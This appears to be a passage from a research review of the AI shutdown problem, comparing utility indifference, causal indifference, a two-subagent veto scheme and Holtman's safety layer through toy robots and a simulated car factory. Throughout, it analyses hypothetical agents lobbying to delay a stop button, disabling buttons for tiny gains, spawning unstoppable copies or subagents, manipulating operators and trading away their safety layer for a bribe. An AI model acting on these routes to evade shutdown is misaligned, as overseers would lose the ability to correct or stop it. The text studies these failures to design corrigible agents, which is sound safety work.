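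The machine's model of the human can also be wrong. In the discussion of the online post *cirl corrigibility is fragile*, one contributor thinks it is impossible to remove every error from this model without simulating human minds, and would prefer machines that stay uncertain about which model is right. They also note that the theory treats "make paperclips" as a single action, though that action could as easily be defined as running a whole factory or taking one small step. The definition affects how long a robot has reason to maintain its switch, because a robot that asks before every trip needs the switch all day, while one that asks once for permission to run the warehouse has no use for it afterwards.

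The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to learn. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is sceptical of this approach because nobody knows how to build such a machine, and anyone who did would not know how to build it correctly. The second objection matters more for a shutdown mechanism. A machine with a slightly wrong idea of what people want will maintain its switch while it is learning, but neglect it once it has confidently learned the wrong thing, which is when people need the switch.

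### When upkeep costs nothing

The remaining premise is that upkeep reduces U_N. This fails when the robot can mend the wire in idle time, but whether it does so then depends on how it breaks ties. Such ties are rarer than they seem, because even an intact mechanism occupies a port and some memory, which the robot might put to the other use Carey had in mind.

A goal that the agent can complete seems more promising, but maintaining the shutdown mechanism would still compete with any action that makes success even slightly more certain. Suppose U_N gives the robot 10 for moving ten pallets by six o'clock and nothing for moving more. The robot finishes at four, but it may be only 99.9 per cent sure that it counted correctly. If a recount would raise that to 99.99 per cent, the recount is worth 10 × 0.0009 = 0.009. Mending the wire is worth nothing to the robot, so it would choose the recount.

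Overseers can also give the agent a reason to maintain the shutdown mechanism without changing its goal. The supervisor might refuse to start the robot each morning until a lamp beside the button shows that the wire is sound. The robot then moves no pallets if it leaves a broken wire alone and 9.9 if it mends it, so it mends it. It still maximises the same U_N, but to do so it now needs the lamp to be lit. If connecting the lamp to a battery reduces its output by 0.05 of a pallet and mending the wire reduces it by 0.1, the robot connects the battery, so the supervisor would have to test the wire with her own meter.

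## Planning for a press and for no press

Designers can also drop the premise that the agent chooses exactly as a U_N maximiser until it observes a press. Suppose the agent gives some weight to U_S from the start, and nothing it does can change that weight. It then has a reason to keep its machines stoppable, because runaway cranes score badly under U_S. The chance of a press plays no part in its calculations, so it has no reason to raise or lower that chance. Several proposals follow this plan, differing mainly in how the agent interprets an unpressed button.

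### A fixed weight on each function

Arbital's article describes the simplest version under the name "naive utility mixing". Before anyone presses the button, the agent values an action *a* at

0.75 × v_N(*a*) + 0.25 × v_S(*a*)

The agent behaves as if the chance of a press were 25 per cent, whatever the chance really is. The formula has no correction term, so nothing cancels the damage an action does under U_S. The construction agent values the quick software at 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −175 and the careful software at 0.75 × 99.9 = 74.925, so it writes the careful software.

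The rule breaks down when the agent can tie the button to something else it cares about. The article's example is an asteroid with a 99 per cent chance of hitting Earth. Suppose U_N is 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits, while U_S does not depend on the asteroid. Then v_N is 1. The agent can take control of the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The button then stays up only in futures where the asteroid misses, so v_N is 100. The chance of a hit is still 99 per cent, but the agent acts as if it had cut it to 25 per cent. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

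Soares and colleagues found the same fault in the indifferent agent, which would build an arm to press its own button whenever a coin landed tails. A fixed weight gives the agent a reason to maintain the shutdown mechanism, but the agent can still gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news.

Armstrong's 2015 paper on value selection helps to explain why fixing the overall weight is not enough. His hypothetical agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it is evenly split on whether it ought to value cakes or deaths. It can ask its programmers first, and it knows they will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake at full value, for a total of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths at half value each, for a total of 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

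Armstrong's first remedy is to require that no action can change the weight the agent expects to end up giving to each goal. He then gives a case where this requirement isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever thing turns out to be easy and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which. A message that the hard thing is the right one leaves the expected weights at one half each but lowers what the agent expects to achieve from 1.5 to 1, so the agent will avoid hearing it. Armstrong therefore requires that no action can change the expected weights given any particular fact. The asteroid scheme meets the first requirement, since the weight on U_S stays at 25 per cent, but breaks the second, since a hit now guarantees a press. He says that nobody yet knows how to build general agents with these features.

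### Setting the button from outside

The agent in the asteroid example goes wrong because it treats an unpressed button as evidence that the asteroid has missed. If something outside the agent's world holds the button up, the button's position is not evidence about the asteroid. Setting the button's state from outside in this way is an intervention, which the "do" in Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience denotes.

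An agent that evaluates U_N under an intervention puts the chance of a hit at 99 per cent with or without its commitment, so the commitment is worth nothing to it. The quantum measurement that Armstrong preferred in 2010 has this property physically.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor combined interventions with a rule for choosing the weights. Arbital's article introduces this rule through a simpler version that fails. The agent should treat the probability of a press as fixed at its correct value. Since its actions affect that probability, it has to find an action that is best given some probability of a press and that also makes that probability correct.

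With ordinary evidence, there may be no such action. Suppose both utility functions score an asteroid hit as a disaster, a hit is 99 per cent likely, and the agent starts by assuming a 10 per cent chance of a press. Pressing only if the asteroid hits then seems to cut the chance of a hit to 10 per cent. But this plan makes a press 99 per cent likely. The agent now does better to press only if the asteroid misses, which seems to cut the chance of a hit to 1 per cent. That plan makes a press only 1 per cent likely, so the agent returns to the first plan. Under an intervention, neither plan affects the apparent chance of a hit, so the agent has no reason to adopt either.

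Taylor writes the general form with an adjustable weight. In the notation used here, the agent maximises

q × E(U_N | do(no press)) + (1 − q) × E(U_S | do(press))

Her three-sided die is a physical way to produce the two interventions. If q is set according to the real chance of a press, the result is a rule like Olah and Taylor's. In her main example, q is one half.

Carey and Everitt call this design causal indifference and give the two functions equal weight. Their agent chooses the policy, meaning its plan for both of its decisions, that maximises

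E(U_N | do(H = 1)) + E(U_S | do(H = 0))

where H = 1 means that the human does not request shutdown and H = 0 means that they do. The agent plans for both cases at once, and treats each as something that its own first decision cannot influence.

### What the agent will give up for upkeep

For the construction agent, the two kinds of software are now worth

quick: 100 + (−1,000) = −900

careful: 99.9 + 0 = 99.9

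and it writes the careful software. Theorem 6 said that the indifferent agent takes the action with the higher v_N by any margin ε, however large the damage δ. The causally indifferent agent compares the two numbers directly and takes the safer action whenever ε is smaller than δ. With unequal weights, it does so whenever q × ε is smaller than (1 − q) × δ.

The designers therefore determine how much the agent will give up to maintain the shutdown mechanism when they choose the scale of U_S. The table uses the same construction example and changes only the score for runaway cranes.

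| Score for runaway cranes under U_S | Quick software | Careful software | Most U_N the agent would give up to avoid them |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −900 | 99.9 | 1,000 |
| −1 | 99 | 99.9 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 99.99 | 99.9 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the agent writes the quick software again. Multiplying U_S by a constant has the same effect as changing its weight, so designers who choose the wrong unit for U_S effectively give it the wrong weight.

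The starting point of the U_S scale mattered for the simple joined function, but it no longer does. When shutting down is worth 2, the warehouse robot values doing its job at 10 + 2 = 12, and barricading the button or alarming the staff at 9 + 2 = 11. When shutting down is worth 20, the figures are 30 and 29. Changing the worth of shutting down changes every option by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the robot's choice.

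Equal weights also make the amount the agent will give up independent of the real chance of a press. If that chance is one in a million, the quick software does only 0.001 units of damage on average, yet the agent would still give up as much as 1,000 units of U_N to avoid it. Soares and colleagues asked how much an agent should devote to preserving its shutdown behaviour. Under causal indifference, the designers determine that amount when they write U_S.

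Olah and Taylor's rule ties the weight to the real chance of a press, which keeps what the agent gives up in proportion to the risk. The drawback is that a fault in the signal path would give the agent a reason to neglect the stopping response as well. Suppose a press counts only when the signal arrives, and the wire has decayed until a signal gets through on one day in 100,000. The agent would then give up only about 0.01 units to make its cranes stoppable, which is less than the 0.1 that the careful software takes.

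Causal indifference also changes the agent's ordinary behavior. According to Taylor, such an agent will gather resources before the button might be pressed and put off important decisions until afterward. Committing early is a gamble on which utility function it will serve. A builder like this might stockpile cement and delay pouring the foundation, even if everyone was happy for it to start.

### What Carey and Everitt prove

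Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* gives parallel results for utility indifference (Proposition 16) and causal indifference (Proposition 17). Both show that, under certain conditions, some value of k, the penalty for failing to shut down, gives the desired behaviour.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Whatever serves U_N best, if no request comes, keeps the human vigilant | Whatever scores best on the combined formula keeps the human vigilant, for every large enough k |
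| Ability to stop | Whatever first decision serves U_N best, the agent can still obey afterwards | At least one policy is obedient |
| Chance of a request | Every instruction has a nonzero probability under every policy | No condition |
| Caution | Every policy is cautious | The policies that score best are cautious |
| Result | The agent stops whenever somebody does request it | The agent would stop if somebody requested it, even if nobody ever does |

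The second row matters most for upkeep. Proposition 16 doesn't cover the construction agent, because the quick software leaves it unable to obey. Proposition 17 requires only that some policy be obedient, and writing the careful software is such a policy. The agent finds it because the formula penalises the others. The condition on the chance of a request disappears because an intervention is defined even for an event that never happens, so the calculation no longer divides by the probability of a press. This also makes the result stronger, because the agent evaluates its response to an imposed request whether or not it expects one. An emergency stop therefore has to work even if nobody uses it.

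The proof of obedience compares the best a disobedient policy can do with the worst an obedient one can do. Suppose expected U_N always lies between −100 and 100. A policy that fails to stop with probability p after a request scores at most 100 − k × p. An obedient policy incurs no penalty, so it scores at least −100. The obedient policy therefore scores higher if k × p is greater than 200, and k must be large enough for this to hold even for the disobedient policy with the smallest p.

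If that policy fails once in 1,000 requests, a k above 200,000 is enough. If it fails once in a million, the bound rises to 200 million, and the agent would then give up 200 units, twice the value of the whole project, to remove a one-in-a-million fault. Guaranteeing perfect obedience therefore pushes the agent towards upkeep "at all costs", which Soares and colleagues rejected. In a particular case a much smaller k may be enough, as 1,000 is for the cranes, but the agent will then tolerate faults that are rare enough or hard enough to remove.

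### The protected stretch of the mechanism

A causally indifferent agent maintains only what lies between the event its designers intervene on and the outcome that U_S scores. The warehouse robot's wire shows why the choice of event matters. Ignoring the stray current, suppose halting is worth 0 under both functions, and continuing to run after the chosen event is worth −20 under U_S.

| First action | Event: the signal reaches the robot | Event: the supervisor pushes the button |
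|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire corroded | 10 | 0 |
| Mend it | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Cut it on purpose | 9.9 | 0 |
| Take the shortcut that cuts it | 10.1 | 0 |

If the event is the arrival of the signal, the robot imagines receiving it whatever the condition of the wire. Every option therefore has the same value as it had for the indifferent robot, and the robot takes the shortcut.

If the event is the push, the robot relies on the wire to learn that it happened. The corroded wire fails to transmit nine pushes in ten, so working when no signal arrives is worth 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, while standing idle all day is worth 0. The robot therefore mends the wire, as it would for any penalty above 0.2. A robot built on utility indifference with the same event mended its wire only when the penalty exceeded 40, and a higher penalty could also make it lock the control room. The causally indifferent robot gains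 nothing from locking the room, since it plans as if the push happens regardless. It might still install a camera instead of mending the wire, if that took less time and detected pushes as reliably.

The agent still has no incentive to protect anything that must happen before the button is pushed. If the control room door sticks, the robot won't free it. If the supervisor doesn't know that the robot is damaging stock, the robot has no reason to tell her. Carey and Everitt say that causal indifference does not give an agent an incentive to inform the human properly. In their example of the manipulated operator, an agent with causal indifference chooses to manipulate, just as one with utility indifference does. Their Proposition 17 therefore needs the same kind of bridging assumption about vigilance as Proposition 16.

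Designers can intervene on an earlier event, as *Stop button* does by intervening on whether a human tries to press the button. Its agent adds two scores. The first is for the button going down and the agent stopping, in the case where somebody tries to press it, and the second is for the agent's ordinary goal, in the case where nobody tries. This gives the agent a reason to look after everything from the attempt onward, including the people who would make it. *Stop button* predicts that the agent would build an elaborate system to detect whether anybody wants to press the button, because a person might trip on the way to it. It also predicts that the agent would keep people alive, since dead people cannot press the button, and concedes that in the worst case the agent might keep them alive in conditions worse than death. The agent still has no reason to tell people anything that would make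 them want to press the button.

The post acknowledges that this design is "not stable under delegation", because the agent has no incentive to connect the machines it sets going to the stop button. In one of the post's scenarios, an agent that halts on command while its drones go on to kill everybody scores highly on both measures. A commenter adds that the agent has a positive incentive to build a copy of itself that isn't connected to the button, since the original can then stop while the copy pursues the ordinary goal.

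The weakness is that the first score rewards the agent for stopping only itself. In Carey and Everitt's model, shutdown happens only when all the subagents have stopped, so leaving a copy running would incur the penalty. The post tentatively suggests another term to measure the agent's continuing impact if the button were pressed.

### Bets that only the agent would take

The agent imagines that something outside the world sets the button, so it ignores what it knows about the button's causes. Taylor names two resulting problems: the agent has an interest in blocking backup means of shutdown, and it is willing to accept bets that make sense only if the button is unrelated to what people want.

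Suppose the warehouse robot's button works perfectly, and its supervisor pushes it on one day in five. Somebody offers the robot a ticket that pays ten pallets' worth of U_N if she pushes the button and it stays up. Because the button works, the ticket will never pay. But a robot that intervenes on the button's movement imagines the button staying up while she still pushes it on one day in five, so it values the ticket at two pallets and would give up one pallet for a ticket every morning. The indifferent robot of the 2015 model would refuse, because it infers from an unpressed button that nobody has pushed it.

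If designers move the event back to the push, the robot no longer makes this bet but makes a different one. Suppose the supervisor always pushes the button after the robot knocks over a rack. The robot now understands the button, but it imagines that she might not push it after such an accident, so it will buy a ticket that pays if a rack falls and no push follows. Wherever designers place the intervention, the agent misjudges the link between that event and its causes. The prospect of shutdown therefore gives it no reason to behave better, as *Stop button* notes about its own design.

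Taylor traces both problems to the agent ignoring worlds where neither hidden mechanism acts, even though those worlds hold nearly all of the real probability. She would prefer a form of indifference that avoids causal counterfactuals, but is unsure whether one exists.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's version of utility indifference preserves shutdown behaviour but takes bad gambles. That description fits causal indifference better than it fits the version Armstrong published. They may have been describing a draft, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced *Corrigibility* in October 2014 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014), when Armstrong's paper was still forthcoming. Armstrong presents his indifferent agent as a template for more complicated agents, such as ones with preferences about learning new values, and leaves those to future work.

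### A veto for each function

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, replaces the weighted sum with a negotiation between two subagents within a single AI. One maximises U_N as if something outside the world will keep the button up, and the other maximises U_S as if something will push it down. If either refuses an action, the AI takes a default action instead.

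One subagent is certain the button will stay up and the other is certain it will go down, so each promises the other full control in the case it considers impossible. The AI therefore follows U_N if the button stays up and U_S if it goes down. Before then, the subagents agree only on actions that both expect to be at least as good as the default. Suppose the default is to do nothing, which scores 0 under U_N and −10 under U_S. The shutdown subagent vetoes the quick software, which scores −1,000 under U_S, and accepts the careful software, which scores 0.

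Here, the amount the AI gives up to maintain the shutdown mechanism depends instead on how the two subagents bargain, and the designers would have to build the bargaining procedure. The U_N subagent would accept software that reduced the project's yield from 100 to 1, because that is still better than doing nothing. The designers would also have to choose the default carefully, because if the shutdown subagent can't do better than doing nothing, it may veto everything and the AI will never do any work. A commenter worries that the shutdown subagent would also veto long-term investments, because it is sure that shutdown will come before they pay off. The reply is that this depends on how U_S scores those investments.

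The proposal covers subagents and successors, which Soares and colleagues' formula does not. But by its own account, it doesn't try to make the AI maintain the shutdown button or look after the human operators. Neither subagent would object to an action because it happened to kill the operators. A commenter asks whether the shutdown subagent would veto removing the button. It would not, because it is certain of a press whatever happens to the hardware. The hope is that the U_N subagent won't bother to remove a button that it expects nobody to press. But if the button's parts were useful elsewhere, the U_N subagent would take them and the shutdown subagent would let it.

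The AI also makes Taylor's bad bets. One suggested fix is to add a third subagent that doesn't care what the AI does and only trades on its internal betting market, using accurate beliefs about the button. This should make the AI's probabilities accurate again, but nobody in the discussion could say whether it would also give the AI a reason to influence the button again.

In 2025 a participant in an online discussion claimed that utility indifference, with a known adjustment to stop the agent managing the news, already solves the problem of switching between two goals. In their example, Bob walks through London towards Tower Bridge and earns more the sooner he arrives. A radio signal may redirect him to St Paul's Cathedral, and his pay then changes to make up for any difference in the length of the walk.

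Bob has no reason to interfere with the transmitter, so the claim may well hold for the narrow problem of switching. But Arbital's article describes a wider problem, in which the agent must also want to preserve the switch and its own response to it. The claim's proponent acknowledges that Bob won't take a route that is one second longer to stay near both places. Bob would be just as unwilling to stop and change the battery in his receiver.

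## Holtman's safety layer and the incentive to protect it

The 2015 model places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Koen Holtman, 2019, revised 2020) places it inside the world, where the agent can rewrite it and an accident can destroy it. Holtman keeps a correction term and adds a penalty. Together they form a safety layer that designers could in principle add to any utility-maximising agent, and Holtman argues that the agent then has a reason to protect the layer. Under certain conditions, his argument works for the agent's own code. The agent's reason to protect the shutdown equipment depends on the penalty, and neither term gives it a reason to look after its overseers.

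### A reward function that the agent can lose

Holtman's agent acts over many time steps. A reward function scores each step, and the agent's utility is the sum of the scores, with later steps counting for less. The agent receives R_N before a press and R_S after one. These rewards are the step-by-step counterparts of U_N and U_S.

In this model, the state of the world includes the agent's current reward function. The agent predicts what each action will lead to, including what it would do itself if that function changed. It scores all of these predictions with its current function, even those in which the change leads it to make something else.

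On the step when the press arrives, the agent also receives a single correction:

f = (what an agent with R_N would collect from here on) − (what an agent with R_S would collect from here on)

The 2015 correction starts from the action before the press and averages over the cases in which a press did or didn't come. Holtman's correction starts from the state of the world when the press arrives, so it never divides by the probability of a press. It also removes the incentive to manage the news. In Holtman's version of the coin-toss example, the agent can build an arm that presses the button if the agent loses a gamble. Under the 2015 correction, the agent gambles even with a 30 per cent chance of winning, while under Holtman's it gambles only if the chance is at least 50 per cent.

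### The car factory

Holtman tested the layer on a simulated factory that runs for 25 time steps. In each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric cars, do nothing, or build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby the public. A petrol car earns 2 before people press the button and −2 afterwards, and an electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of step 6 because they no longer want petrol cars.

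Without the safety layer, the agent lobbies to delay the button press, because each step of delay lets it earn 20 instead of 10 and a step of lobbying loses it only 2. When its lobbying is weak, it lobbies once and gains one extra step. When one act of lobbying can delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, the press never comes. With the correction term, the agent never lobbies, even when one act could move the press by five steps. It builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that.

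The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly by running a copy of the simulator. The results therefore show which incentives the reward functions give an ideal planner in one small world that Holtman designed.

### Why the agent protects its shutdown reward

Any agent of this kind tends to preserve its reward function, since a version of itself with different aims would do things that score worse by its current reward function. Holtman calls this incentive emergent because it follows from maximising utility without anyone writing it in. It is less obvious that the incentive extends to R_S, because the correction term might compensate for damage to R_S, as it does for the construction agent's runaway cranes.

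Suppose ten steps remain when the button is pressed, and later steps are not discounted. An agent with R_N would earn 10 × 20 = 200 from petrol cars, and an agent with R_S would earn 10 × 10 = 100 from electric ones. The correction is therefore 200 − 100 = 100, and the factory agent ends up with 100 + 100 = 200, the amount it would have earned without a press.

Suppose the agent considers rewriting R_S so that a petrol car earns 1.5 after a press. The rewritten agent would keep building petrol cars, which are worth −200 under the current R_S. The correction stays at 100, because it subtracts what an agent with the original R_S would collect, and that agent would still build electric cars. The total is −200 + 100 = −100, which is 300 less than the agent would get by leaving R_S unchanged.

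If the electric assembly line breaks down, however, the correction does compensate the agent. An agent with the original R_S couldn't build electric cars either, so the subtracted amount falls along with the agent's actual reward. The correction therefore doesn't cover losses that occur because the agent's own code stops pursuing R_S, but it does cover losses that even an agent still pursuing R_S couldn't avoid. The cranes in the construction example cause the second kind of loss.

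Holtman's agent keeps its shutdown code while Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's self-modifying agent discards it because their correction terms subtract different quantities. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein subtract the most U_S that the agent can expect to get, which falls when the agent damages its own code. Holtman subtracts the U_S that an undamaged agent would get.

Holtman checked this by letting the factory agent rewrite its rewards in step 3 without losing any production. The agent did not raise the post-press reward for petrol cars from −2 to 1 or more. It was indifferent to raising it to 0.5, because an electric car would still have earned more and the agent's behaviour would not have changed. For his proofs, Holtman adds a rule that the agent leaves its function unchanged in such ties.

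The agent's incentive to protect R_S shrinks as a button press becomes less likely, and disappears if a press is impossible. If the chance of a press is one in a million, a loss of 300 becomes an expected loss of 0.0003, and the agent would discard its shutdown code for any gain larger than that. A corroded wire that makes a press less likely to register therefore also weakens the agent's reason to maintain its shutdown code, even though the two faults are separate.

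Holtman attributes part of the 2015 failure to the model, in which nothing can damage the agent's utility function, so the agent has no reason to spend resources protecting it. He later backed away from this diagnosis and blamed the formula for conditioning on an unpressed button when it should have used an intervention. Neither explanation accounts for the runaway cranes, because an agent that imagines something holding the button up still prefers the quick software, and Holtman's own agent neglects its equipment until he adds the penalty.

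### A penalty for losing the means to stop

In another simulation, an outside process will destroy the factory's ability to build electric cars at step 10. The agent can prevent this at step 3 by giving up one car. With the correction term alone, it doesn't, so it builds electric cars for three steps after the press and then stands idle for the rest of the run.

The correction term also makes the agent invest as if the button will never be pressed. When it can build a production line that makes 20 petrol cars per step, it stops production in step 6 to build one, even though it knows the button will be pressed before the line makes any cars.

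Holtman's remedy is a penalty, g, which he adds to R_N:

g = −10,000 if an agent with R_S, starting from this state, could collect less than 5 in total; otherwise 0

The correction term f doesn't cancel this penalty, because g is part of the normal reward. That means g affects both the agent's real score before a press and the imagined normal future that f adds afterwards. In the simulation, the electric line would fail four steps after the press, but the imagined future includes those later steps and their penalties, so the agent gives up the car at step 3. The penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

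In the construction example, any threshold between −1,000 and 0 would make the agent write the careful software.

Holtman's safety layer writes upkeep into the normal goal, so the premise that U_N gives no value to the shutdown mechanism is false here. Holtman adds a sixth requirement to the five from 2015, which is that the agent must have a reason to maintain the sensors and actuators (the parts that act on the world) that it needs for its shutdown behaviour to be "minimally successful". Once an agent with R_S could collect 5, the threshold, the real agent has no reason to do more upkeep.

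### Subagents and successors

Holtman divides the 2015 demand about other machines into two parts. First, successors must keep the shutdown behaviour, and he relies on the incentive to protect the reward function to ensure that they do. Second, subagents must be stoppable. The penalty gives the agent a reason to ensure this when a subagent does the main task, such as building whole petrol cars. For subagents with narrower tasks, he relies on an incentive that he expects any advanced agent to have.

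In the simulation, the agent can build a second petrol line run by a subagent. One version stops on a signal from the main agent, and the other ignores all signals. Both take the same resources to build. Holtman compared four designs:

| Design | Does it lobby about the button? | Does it give up a car to save the electric line? | Which second line does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, no penalty | Yes | Yes | The stoppable one |
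| Correction only | No | No | Either |
| Correction and penalty | No | Yes | The stoppable one |
| 90 per cent of the correction, no penalty | Yes, a little | Not tested | The stoppable one |

The last row confirms that weakening the correction protects the stopping response at the price of some interest in the button.

The penalty works here because an unstoppable line would build 10 petrol cars a step after a press, which R_S scores at −20. The main line can earn only 10, so the total falls below the threshold. The penalty would not prevent a smaller unstoppable line. If that line built four petrol cars a step, R_S would score them at −8 and the main line at 10, a net gain of 2 a step. With three or more steps left, an agent with R_S could still collect more than 5.

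The stoppable line stops one step after it receives the signal. The agent with the correction sends the signal only after the button is pressed, so the line builds another 10 unwanted petrol cars. The agent without the correction foresees the press and counts those cars as a loss, so it sends the signal one step early.

Holtman points out a larger gap. R_S counts complete cars, so it gives no negative score to a subagent that runs a line making only petrol engines. None of the four designs has a reason to make that subagent stoppable. Holtman expects that an advanced agent would usually want to anyway, because it won't be sure which subgoals it will pursue later and will prefer subagents that it can stop and redirect. He assumes that this is enough to meet the demand, and welcomes extra protection. But this gives the agent a reason to keep control of its subagents only for its own purposes.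 After the button is pressed, it could stop the engine line, but R_S would still give it no reason to.

Society could also make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without, so the agent would choose them to save resources. Designers could write a broader penalty, but they would need to define both "subagent" and "stopped". Holtman illustrates the difficulty with a hobby club that the agent founds and subsidises, where people build engines for the agent's cars. After the stop button is pressed, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether the agent should also disband the club or stop its members from founding another with their own money.

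### What the proof assumes

Holtman proves that after a press the agent chooses exactly as an agent with R_S would, and that before a press it chooses exactly as an agent with R_N and the penalty would. The proof needs three conditions:

- **C1:** In every situation, the agent's chosen action leaves its reward function unchanged. The same must hold for the two simpler agents in the comparison.
- **C2:** The reward functions give the same events the same score, whichever function the agent carries.
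- **C3:** The rest of the world responds to an action in the same way, whichever function the agent carries.

C1 assumes that the safety layer survives, which is what the protective incentive is supposed to bring about. The theorem shows that the layer works for as long as it survives. The incentive makes survival more likely but can't guarantee it. Holtman thinks some version of C1 is unavoidable, and that whether it holds in practice will depend on how robustly people build the agent and on the society around it.

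An agent can gain by making C3 false. Suppose it builds a detector that reads its reward function and sabotages electric car production if it finds only R_S there. The real agent's function contains R_S as one part, so the detector never goes off. But the correction subtracts what an agent with only R_S would collect, and that imagined agent would trigger the sabotage. The subtracted amount falls, so the real agent receives a larger correction after a press. In the simulations, the agent builds the detector, and at most levels of lobbying power it then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the gain sooner. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. It exploits the same difference between the real and imagined agents that makes the agent protect its code.

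Shielding the agent's computer and surrounding it with noise generators would make such a detector hard to build. Holtman finds this unsatisfying and offers a second version of the correction term, which needs only a condition like C1. In this version, the imagined agent carries the same function as the real one, so a detector can't tell the two agents apart. The calculation treats that function as R_S for the subtraction.

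The change seems to weaken the protection of R_S. The calculation makes this substitution only for the original function and leaves a corrupted function as it is. The agent that rewrote R_S and builds petrol cars for ten steps after the press collects −200 by the original R_S, and this is now the subtracted amount. Its petrol cars would earn 200 by R_N, so the correction is 200 − (−200) = 400 and the total is −200 + 400 = 200, the same as for an agent that left its code alone. Holtman proves the incentive to protect R_S only for the first version of the correction, although he says that the second also meets all six demands. With the second version, the rule for ties would apparently keep this agent from rewriting R_S only as long as doing so saved it nothing.

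### Bribes and broken agents

Holtman doesn't claim that the layer survives everything. In one of his imaginary universes, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, and no design could keep an agent corrigible there.

In another simulation, a cat appears just before step 3 and offers extra petrol cars if the agent deletes its correction term. With its default lobbying power, the agent refuses four cars and accepts six. Once the correction term is gone, it lobbies to delay the stop button being pressed. The agent can foresee the offer, and at some levels of lobbying power it starts lobbying before the cat arrives, to put its altered successor in a position that scores well by the original function. The agent thus gives up its layer if the offer is large enough, in this case a little over half of one step's production.

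Holtman can raise the number of cars the agent requires to accept a change to its reward function by subtracting a further 10,000 whenever that change occurs. The agent then refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. This penalty would give an agent with the second correction term a reason to keep R_S intact. But if the penalty is too large, the agent will devote a lot of resources to defences against unlikely accidents, such as giant meteorites. An attacker could also extort cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat was barely credible.

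The incentive no longer protects the layer once the function has changed, because an agent protects whatever function it currently has. An agent that has lost its layer has no reason to restore it, and some reason to stop people from doing so. Holtman suggests rewarding the agent for raising an alarm when it expects to lose its function. He thinks an advanced agent would probably call for help even without this reward if doing so made an attack less likely to succeed. One problem he leaves open is how to make the layer fail gracefully.

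### The button, the wire and the overseers

The correction term makes the agent indifferent to a press, so it is certain to leave the button alone only if interfering would reduce its production. In another simulation, the agent can press the button or permanently disable it in step 3, and either action can change that step's car production. If production would fall by 1 per cent, the agent does neither. If production would stay the same, it might press the button, disable it or ignore it. If production would rise by 1 per cent, it always does one or the other, and it will permanently disable the button to gain a tenth of a car.

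Holtman therefore asks designers to make the button physically hard to press or disable. In his example, a process in the agent's computer checks for regular messages from an operations centre that permit the agent to keep using R_N. The centre signs the messages with a secret key, and if they stop, the agent acts as if the button had been pressed. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. The checking process is part of the reward function, so the agent has a reason to protect it. Designers could also add a penalty to R_N for any object that enters a safety zone around the computer and the receiver, though the agent might find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

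The warehouse robot with a corroded wire kept working because no shutdown signal reached it. An agent that needs regular permission to keep running stops when the link fails. Its owners then have a reason to repair the link, because they are losing production, but the agent still has no reason to do so.

The penalty g doesn't give the agent an incentive to protect the shutdown mechanism either. It depends on what an agent with R_S could achieve from the present state, not on whether a button press would switch the real agent to R_S, so a dead wire leaves it unchanged. Holtman's sixth demand mentions sensors, but the penalty covers only those that an agent already pursuing R_S would use.

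The overseers are outside the layer. Holtman sees an advantage in the agent's indifference to how long people take to notice, discuss and correct bad behaviour, since an ordinary agent would try to prolong every stage. But an indifferent agent has no reason to shorten any stage either, for example by telling people what they have missed. In the revised version, Holtman notes that his later work describes an agent that meets all six demands and still lobbies people for other reasons.

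### The discussion with Holtman

In an online thread about the paper, Holtman also writes that if the agent noticed people might be planning to press the button, it would have no motive to find out why unless R_N gave it one. He says this makes the agent "a non-learner when it comes to certain topics". He sees the button as a separate safety layer, to be combined with an agent that learns what people want.

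His main critic in the thread co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how trained systems can acquire goals their designers didn't choose. The critic doubts that designers can give an agent a particular utility function at all. Training a model on a reward that includes the layer might produce a model that behaves well only during training. The critic expects this problem to be harder to solve than making sure the penalty misses nothing or setting its size.

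Holtman agrees that training can lose some of the layer's properties. He would prefer to train the agent first and then add the layer by transforming the agent's software. This is easy for the agents in his paper, which search through possible actions and score the results. He doesn't know whether or how it could work for a neural network.

The critic raises three problems with adding the layer after training. The trained model may be too opaque to modify in this way. It could act dangerously during training, before it has the layer. And a model with a separate layer might work out how to disable it. Holtman replies to the third problem that the agent might know exactly how to disable the layer but not want to, because the transformation also adds an incentive to preserve it. He makes an exception for agents that have already succumbed to an attack.

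The reply holds only if the transformation worked. The incentive to preserve the layer comes from the combined reward function, so only an agent that actually maximises that function has this incentive. If a network kept the goals it acquired in training and the layer merely filtered its actions, those goals could give it a reason to remove the filter. Holtman's proof starts from an agent that already has the right function, so it doesn't address the critic's doubt about whether designers can produce such an agent.

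The critic prefers agents that care only about their reward within the current episode of work, and so gain nothing by influencing people's later decisions. Holtman thinks this could be useful in the short term, but asks how designers would ensure that every successor was equally short-sighted. His layer changes the agent's goals but not its foresight, so an agent that plans far ahead can see why its successors should keep the layer. He concedes that his design still has "some hairy problems with agent modification and sub-agents", though he has found them easier to work on than preserving short-sightedness.

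## Making a working switch a goal or a constraint

Holtman's penalty gives an agent no reason to repair the wire from its shutdown button. Designers can instead use the agent's goals or constraints to protect the switch. They might reward the agent for keeping the switch usable, forbid any plan that leaves it unusable, or make the agent want to be turned off, so that it needs the switch.

### Nayebi's five scores

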